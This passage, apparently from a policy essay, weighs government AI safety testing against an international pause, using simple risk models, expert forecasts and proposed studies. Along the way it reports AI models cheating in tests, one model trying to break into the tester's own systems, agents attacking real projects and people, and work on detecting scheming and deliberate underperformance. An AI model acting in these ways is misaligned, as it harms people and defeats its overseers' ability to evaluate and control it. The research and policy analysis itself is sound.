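| Somebody acts on 10% of findings | 2.5% | 28% | 9% |
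| Somebody acts on 90% of findings | 22.5% | 28% | 80% |
| The pause has a 30% chance of holding | 10% | 4% | Never |
| The pause has a 90% chance of holding | 10% | 52% | 19% |
| A pause that holds removes 20% of the risk | 10% | 4% | Never |
| A failed pause adds no risk | 10% | 36% | 28% |
| A failed pause adds 60% | 10% | 12% | 83% |

The chance that a pause holds matters most. If it is below 37.5%, testing reduces risk more than a pause does, even if states are certain to sign. If it is below 25%, signing a pause increases risk.

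The chance of a pause holding also depends on its planned length. If safety work cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 0.1, the previous section's formula gives an *s* of about 60% for a nine-year pause. If the pause has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, nine years is also about the best length, and an agreed pause cuts the risk by about 30%. If the yearly chance is 10%, the best length falls to about five years and the cut to 15%. States would then need about a two-in-three chance of agreeing for the pause to reduce risk more than testing. These figures slightly understate the benefit of long pauses, because the model leaves out safety work finished before a pause collapses.

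The risk of catastrophe affects whether a pause holds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about devices that would enforce rules inside AI chips, assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if states don't coordinate. It estimates that cheating would look rational to a state only if it believed it had about a three-in-four chance of winning the race that way. Inspectors who detect cheating quickly lower that chance, which makes a pause more stable.

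A much higher risk can have the opposite effect. In Gan's model of a pause between two powers, a race from the start carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leading country would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to resume racing if the other cheats isn't credible. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat credible. With Gan's usual monitoring costs, the two countries could sustain the agreement only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts almost no time unless monitoring becomes cheaper. A single value of *h* can't represent these effects.

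### Misuse and loss of control

Averages can also mislead because the two strategies suit different dangers. The next table assumes that testing works better against misuse, where testers can often find a weakness and developers can often repair it, and that a pause works better against loss of control. For both dangers, it assumes that a pause has a 60% chance of holding and adds 20% to the risk if it fails.

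| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that tests detect | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that somebody acts | 50% | 30% |
| Share of the detected risk that the action removes | 60% | 20% |
| **Testing cuts risk by** | **21%** | **1.8%** |
| Share of the risk that a pause removes if it holds | 20% | 80% |
| **An agreed pause cuts risk by** | **4%** | **40%** |
| The pause wins if *q* is above | Never | 4.5% |

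Someone who worries only about misuse should choose testing whatever the chance of a treaty, but someone who worries only about loss of control should choose the pause even if that chance is as low as one in twenty.

Most people worry about both, in different proportions. If loss of control makes up half of the total risk, the pause reduces risk more when *q* is above 52%. If it makes up 90%, that threshold falls to 10%. If it makes up 10%, testing reduces risk more at any value of *q*. Two people who agree about AISI's record and the prospects for diplomacy can still give opposite answers if only one of them thinks loss of control is the main danger.

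### The cost of false reassurance

Testing can also add risk. Suppose a good test result makes people less careful, which raises the undetected risk by a fraction *f*. The net gain from testing is then *d* × *a* × *m* − (1 − *d*) × *f*. If *f* is 10%, the original inputs give a gain of 5% instead of 10%, and the pause reduces risk more if *q* is above 18%. If *f* is 20%, the net gain is zero.

False reassurance does the most damage where tests are weakest. With the inputs in the second table, testing for misuse remains worthwhile until *f* reaches 70%, but even a small loss of caution would make testing for loss of control harmful, because its threshold is about 2.6%.

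A treaty can also make governments complacent while somebody trains a model in secret. The calculation includes this effect in *b*.

### What the next pound or vote would change

With the original numbers, raising *a* by one percentage point cuts the risk by another 0.25 points, and raising *q* by one point cuts it by another 0.28. Because these effects are nearly equal, someone with money or influence to spend would reduce risk more by using it on whichever input it would raise further.

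A low *q* is therefore no reason in itself to give up on a pause. Raising the chance of a treaty from 2% to 3% is worth as much as raising it from 40% to 41%. But the first increase may be harder to achieve, because a few more campaigners are unlikely to change the mind of a president who wants to win the race.

Money mostly improves detection. Another £10 million a year would add about 15% to AISI's budget. If that raised *d* from 50% to 55%, testing would cut the risk by another 1 point. Campaigners or diplomats with the same £10 million would have to raise *q* by about 3.6 points to achieve the same reduction.

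Political effort does more to raise *a*. Suppose a law required tests and a halt after bad results, and this raised *a* from 40% to 60%. The risk would fall by another 5 points, and supporters of a pause would have to raise *q* by 18 points to match that. The law is probably easier to achieve, because it doesn't need China's consent.

The answer changes for loss of control. With the second table's inputs, the same rise in *a* cuts that risk by only 1.2 points, because tests detect little of it and developers often can't fix the problems tests find. A 3-point rise in *q* would cut it by the same amount.

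If *q* is 10%, using verification research to add a point to *h* cuts the risk by just 0.08 points, because better inspections are useful only if states sign. But governments may be more willing to sign an agreement they can check, so better inspections could also raise *q*. Most of their value might come from that.

### When testing helps a pause, and when it gets in the way

Governments can pursue both strategies. If *q* were 20% and a pause removed the same share of the risk left after testing as it would without testing, the two together would cut the risk by about 15%, compared with 10% for testing alone and 5.6% for a pause alone.

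Testing can also make a pause more likely. A METR employee, in the forum post *total research transparency would be nice*, describes METR's job as building a prototype of the audits and transparency rules that a slowdown would need. Auditors who learn to work inside companies could later become treaty inspectors. Suppose such work raised *q* from 10% to 15% and *h* from 60% to 70%. The expected gain from a pause would rise from 2.8% to 5.4%, so testing would add 2.6 points to the 10 it contributes directly.

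Testing could instead ease the pressure for a treaty. If reassuring results lowered *q* from 30% to 10%, the expected gain from a pause would fall by 5.6 points, leaving testing with a net gain of 4.4 points. To cancel the benefit of testing, *q* would have to fall by 36 points, which is impossible if the chance of a treaty started below 36%. If only loss of control is counted, a fall of 4.5 points would cancel the benefit.

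The public results of 2026 mostly increased the pressure, but reassuring results that only companies and ministers see could ease it.

How governments respond to a bad result also matters. IFP proposes setting thresholds for AI systems that do AI research. When a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff towards serving customers or making the research safer. Because this response is milder than a halt, governments might act on more warnings, which would raise *a*. But each action would probably remove less risk, which would lower *m*.

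Waiting for better tests before seeking a pause could make the pause less effective. Scher and colleagues warn that AI hardware will keep spreading in the meantime and become harder to track. If that lowered *h* from 60% to 40%, an agreed pause would cut the risk by 12% instead of 28%.

### What experts have estimated

The best real estimates concern biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers.

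| Scenario | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, the safeguards removed 0.85 of 1.25 percentage points of risk, or 68%, which is the closest thing to a real estimate of *m*. Not all of that reduction is due to testing, because DNA companies can screen their customers without anybody testing a model. If all of it were, testing would cut the risk by 13.6% with the original *d* and *a*, and the pause would reduce risk more only if *q* was above 49%. The study also asked the experts to assume the safeguards were in place, so it gives no estimate of *d* or *a*.

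Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

Forecasters in a follow-up study overestimated how much AI would help novices in the lab. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to finish the three main tasks, and 12% of those with only the internet. The real figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Virologists made the worst predictions and practised forecasters the best.

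The result slightly lowered forecasters' estimates of the risk of a major outbreak. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much models from late 2026 would help.

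For loss of control, the nearest figures come from simulations and personal judgements. Gan started from the AI Futures Project's judgement that full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The simulated risk was 80% with two countries racing, and it fell to 7% when both paused for two years while safety research continued. That reduction corresponds to an *s* of about 91%.

That result is based on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the second country's AI remains dangerous until that country builds such AI too, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 79%, an *s* of about 20%. With the other original inputs, a pause would reduce risk more than evaluation bodies in the first case if *q* was above 21%, but would never do so in the second.

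A companion paper by Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares rules for three rival companies. Raising every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power would lower the risk from 75% to 53.6%. A common limit on the computing power they spend on making AI more capable would lower it to 4.1%, because the race would last 69 months instead of 18. Gan concludes that audits like those in the White House Accord would not slow the race, since each company would still gain as much from going faster.

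The advantage of a speed limit disappears if a foreign rival keeps racing. In Gan's two-country simulation, the best common limit for the leading country's companies lowers the global risk from 80% to 57%, as does requiring them to spend 25% of their computing power on safety. A one-year pause by the leading country alone, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29%, nearly as low as the 27% from a joint pause of the same length. But if the leader paused alone for longer, the other country would overtake it, so only a joint pause could last two years, which would lower the risk to 7%. Both papers rely on the AI Futures Project's guesses, so neither is independent evidence that those guesses are right.

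Surveys of experts have mostly asked which measures they support. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 of whom replied. Of the respondents, 98% agreed that companies should test models for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit them. This agreement does not show how much risk testing removes.

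The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes an effort. He still recommends working mainly on two plans that need much less political will. In one, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on safety. In the other, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. His estimates are one person's judgement, and the 7% can't be attributed to a halt alone because his most cautious plan includes a slow, controlled return to AI development.

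## What evidence would show which reduces risk more

Researchers could replace some of the model's invented inputs with measurements, but they can't directly measure how many catastrophes each strategy prevents. Catastrophes are rare, a prevented one leaves no trace, and nobody can compare a world that paused with one that only tested.

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and that testing would cut it by 10% and a pause by 28%. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years would be about 90% with neither strategy, 91% with testing and 93% with a pause. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of which strategy worked. To distinguish the 1% annual risk from the 0.9% risk with testing by normal statistical standards, researchers would have to observe two worlds, one at each risk level, for about 150,000 years each.

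### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Those who act early may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers.

The dilemma is worse for dangers from future abilities. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence about AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security, but the evidence about future abilities comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Evaluation bodies have a record mostly on the better-documented dangers, while the case for a pause rests mostly on the future ones. A government that simply counted the evidence would favour testing, partly because testing deals with the dangers that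 are easiest to study.

The assessment used evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 shows how quickly a careful review can become outdated, though it doesn't refute that conclusion, because people stopped the agents.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. A binding international pause would be one of the heaviest commitments available. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard makes governments neglect some dangers, because the available evidence is biased.

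The bias arises partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. The bias also arises because a good record can mislead people about rare failures. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded on its tenth launch, and nine successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

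Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence in order to delay regulation, and that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties it didn't disclose. Those ties are a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it, such as by requiring them to report safety tests. They accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think limited evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce evidence with little burden.

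This argument supports evaluation bodies more directly than it supports a pause, because a pause is a substantive rule. Government institutes come first on Casper and colleagues' list of 15 measures for producing evidence. In February 2025 the UK had its institute but none of the other 14 measures, while the EU had at least partly adopted 14 of the 15.

The two camps agree on more than their rhetoric implies. Advocates of evidence-based policy also want governments to produce evidence, and some want governments to agree in advance how they would respond to particular findings, which would be the kind of trigger that conditional treaties use.

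### Evidence about testing

A direct check on evaluation bodies is to count how many later incidents their tests had flagged. Each warning should be specific and dated, and should have reached the developer before the incident. AISI published its results on cheating on 21 July 2026, ten days after the attack on Hugging Face began. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, and that one tried to get into AISI's own testing systems through an outside service. These findings resemble the attack, but AISI would have to show that it told OpenAI about them before the attack began.

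The total number of incidents is also uncertain. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a NIST report which found that AI incident reporting has no agreed definitions or consistent criteria. An evaluation body could improve its score by leaving out incidents it missed, or by warning about everything. To prevent this, an independent panel could choose the incidents, and testers could deposit a limited number of sealed predictions before each release.

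Records of past tests can provide evidence sooner. After its own incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Researchers could search such records for signs of behaviour that later caused trouble. If the signs were there, evaluation bodies need to read their results better; if not, they need to change the tests.

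Replaying an incident can also turn one event into many observations. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from shortly before its attack on a real software project, and the model attacked again in 83% of runs. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of runs, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports Anthropic's claim that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Outsiders could test that claim by mixing the replays with harmless transcripts and checking which ones the systems flag.

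The share of serious findings that developers fix before release would show whether warnings matter. AISI would need to log each finding when it made it, so that nobody could leave out the unfixed ones, and a different team would retest the fixes a few months later. Developers might have found some of the weaknesses themselves, so AISI could randomly choose which minor ones to report at once and which to report a month later, since delaying reports of serious ones would be irresponsible. Comparing the two groups would show how much its reports speed up repairs.

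Comparing results from independent testers would show whether a result depends on who ran the test. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that the British and American institutes use different methods. The AI Security Institute has run joint tests with its American counterpart since 2024, most recently on the Chinese model Kimi K3, but partners who share methods and results can't check each other independently. To do that, they would have to test the same models separately and then compare conclusions.

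Simple percentages overstate agreement between testers because some agreement happens by chance. Two testers who each called 90% of models safe at random would agree 82% of the time. If they agreed on 85% of models, they would score only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Even if they agreed perfectly, both could have missed the same danger.

In the last study, one team would secretly train dangerous abilities or habits into some models and leave others alone, and a second team would try to tell which were which. The untouched models would serve as a control group, which many existing tests lack. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that AISI criticised tests of whether AIs secretly pursue their own aims, known as scheming, for lacking hypotheses and control conditions.

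AISI's exercise with ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance was an early version of such a study. Its main weakness is that planted faults may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident. Even a small study could be informative. If testers found seven of ten planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be 35% to 93%, which would rule out a very low rate.

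### Evidence about a pause

Governments can test parts of a pause without agreeing to one. In a first trial, a data centre operator could run training and inference on a secret schedule and disguise some of the training. Inspectors would then try to work out what the chips were doing, using only power readings or whatever other data a treaty would allow. Kimpson and colleagues got good results with simulated power readings, so a trial with real ones is the natural next step.

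Staged violations could test whether inspectors would catch a country breaking a pause, but they would be hard to make realistic. A government could give a team several hundred chips and ask it to train a model in secret while inspectors searched for it using shipping records, satellites and interviews. The team couldn't imitate a state that controls its own police and tax office, so a high detection rate would be an optimistic estimate of how often inspectors would catch a real violation. A low rate would be strong evidence against a pause that relied on the same methods.

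Short agreements would show whether states keep their promises, but not whether they would keep a long one. A pause with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 97% chance of lasting six months but a 63% chance of lasting nine years. States would have to keep 23 short agreements in a row before anyone could be 95% confident that the success rate of such agreements was above 87.5%. Observers would learn more from how governments behaved during one or two agreements, such as whether they admitted inspectors or stockpiled chips.

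Researchers could also study how much safety work achieves when models stop improving, which Belrose and pause supporters disagreed about in 2023. A funder could randomly assign some safety teams to models at least nine months old and let others use the newest ones. Judges would then test all the teams' methods on a newer model with planted faults, without knowing which team had produced which method. If the teams with older models did nearly as well, a pause would do little harm to safety research. The funder could repeat the test each year to see how quickly the number of missed faults fell.

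### Results that would favour each side

Each study needs a threshold set before it begins, or both sides will claim that the result supports them. With the original inputs, a pause reduces risk more than testing if the chance of a treaty is above 36%. A result could count as favouring a pause if it lowered this break-even chance below 20%, and as favouring testing if it raised it above 50%.

Most of the thresholds below come from applying that rule with the other inputs unchanged. The inspection thresholds are the detection rates that deterred cheating in the earlier game between two states, 40% for a quick response and 67% for a slow one. The thresholds for agreement between testers follow a common statistical convention, and the times are rough guesses.

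| Indicator | Favours testing | Favours a pause | Who could run the study | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later incidents that tests had flagged | Above 70% | Below 28% | An independent panel with access to dated test records | 2 years or more |
| Serious findings fixed before release and still fixed on a retest | Above 28% | Below 11% | AISI, with an outside auditor | 1 year |
| Agreement between testers, from 0 (chance) to 1 | Above 0.6 | Below 0.2 | Three members of the international network | 6 months |
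| Planted faults that testers find | Above 70% | Below 28% | One institute to plant them and another to search | 3 to 6 months |
| Disguised training runs that inspectors recognise | Below 40% | Above 67% | An evaluation body and a data centre operator | 1 year |
| Staged secret projects that inspectors find in time | Below 40% | Above 67% | Two allied governments | 1 to 2 years |
| Short agreements that states keep | Below 50% | Above 87.5% | The US and China | Several years |
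| Yearly fall in missed faults without newer models, for a five-year pause | Below 12% | Above 49% | A research funder | 1 to 2 years |

These thresholds depend on their inputs, so the two sides should agree on the inputs first. They should also score misuse and loss of control separately. If testers flagged 90% of hacking incidents and 10% of escapes, and there were equal numbers of each, their combined score would be 50%. That average would hide the low score on escapes, which matters most to pause advocates.

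The people running a study may also influence its result. An institute whose budget depends on finding planted faults would prefer obvious ones, and a pause campaign would prefer a staged violation that is easy to detect. Supporters of each strategy could reduce this bias by designing the hardest reasonable test of their own claim and letting the other side run it.

### Natural experiments

Governments and companies have accidentally created some rough comparisons. In August 2026 AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents attacked real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. Models released during that gap may have received less government testing than those released before or after it.

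| Event in 2026 | Possible comparison | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's break in high-risk cyber tests | Safeguards of models released during the break and afterwards | Developers tightened their own controls after the Hugging Face hack |
| The 17-day loss of access | Flaws found after release in the three models AISI couldn't test beforehand | American agencies may have tested the same models |
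| US restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Cyberattacks during the suspension and afterwards | Attackers could use other models, and training continued |
| The companies' own pauses | Incidents before and after each pause | Companies paused just after unusually bad events |
| Start of EU enforcement | The same model's safeguards in Europe and elsewhere | Developers may use one set of safeguards everywhere |

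The confounder in the fourth row would make almost any pause look successful, because an unusually bad month is often followed by a better one. The second comparison has too few models. The effort needed to jailbreak two earlier systems differed 40-fold, so a difference among three models could easily have nothing to do with AISI.

None of these events involved a long halt to frontier training, so they are better evidence about testing than about a pause. They are still worth recording, and AISI could make future events more useful by randomly choosing which developer's model to test first when it can't test several at once.

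### Which study to run first

The value of information is how much better a decision becomes, on average, if people learn something before making it. A study that couldn't change the decision has no value in this sense.

For example, suppose the chance of a treaty is 30%. Testing cuts the risk by 10%, and a pause cuts it by 8.4% on average (30% of 28%), so a government would choose testing. But suppose tests are equally likely to detect 90% or 10% of the risk. Testing would then cut the risk by either 18% or 2%. A perfect study of planted faults would show which, and the government would choose testing in the first case and a pause in the second. The study would therefore raise the average cut by 3.2 percentage points, from 10% to 13.2%.

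The next table compares this with a perfect trial of inspections, which would show whether a pause had a 90% or a 30% chance of holding. The loss-of-control row uses the earlier inputs for that danger and assumes that tests detect either 50% or 10% of it.

| Situation | Value of the planted-fault study | Value of the inspection trial |
|---|---|---|
| All risk, 30% chance of a treaty | 3.2 points | 2.8 points |
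| All risk, 5% chance of a treaty | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control only, 5% chance of a treaty | 0.5 points | 0.65 points |

Neither study is worth anything in the second row, because testing remains the better choice whatever the result. A real study would also be worth less than these figures, because it could give the wrong answer. If the planted-fault study were right 80% of the time, its value in the first row would fall from 3.2 points to 1.6.

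The table also assumes a trial can't change the chance of a treaty. If a successful inspection trial raised that chance from 5% to 15%, the trial's value for reducing loss-of-control risk would rise from 0.65 to about 4.2 points. This is a strong argument for inspection trials even when a treaty looks unlikely.

The planted-fault study should probably start first because it is quick, needs no foreign government and would help both sides, since a conditional treaty also needs good tests. Meanwhile, governments could negotiate access to a data centre for the inspection trial. AISI already applies similar reasoning within individual evaluations, using a tool that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise.

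### Why waiting for proof favours one side

While governments wait for these results, companies will continue training new models and evaluation bodies will continue testing them. Requiring proof before any change therefore keeps in place the policy that supporters of testing already want. Evaluation bodies also produce evidence as they work, whereas much of the evidence about a pause can come only from trying one. As chips and training methods keep spreading, a later pause becomes harder to enforce.

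How much evidence a government requires should depend on what each mistake would cost. In the earlier example, stopping a model cost £10 billion and releasing a dangerous one cost £200 billion, so stopping was worthwhile once the chance of danger passed 5%. A minister who waited until that chance reached 95% would accept an average loss of up to £190 billion to avoid a cost of £10 billion. A long worldwide pause would cost far more than stopping one model and might not hold, so it would need stronger evidence than a 5% chance of danger.

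Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Green was talking about tobacco, whose harms researchers could count in hospitals, so his remark is better evidence about how companies behave than about how dangerous AI is.

The opposite rule, that developers must prove a model safe before training it, would favour a pause because developers might struggle to prove this without new models. Governments can weaken the effect of either rule by setting a deadline for evidence in advance. For example, they could agree that if evaluation bodies haven't published a planted-fault study by the end of 2027, governments will treat detection as below the 28% threshold when deciding how much effort to put into a treaty.
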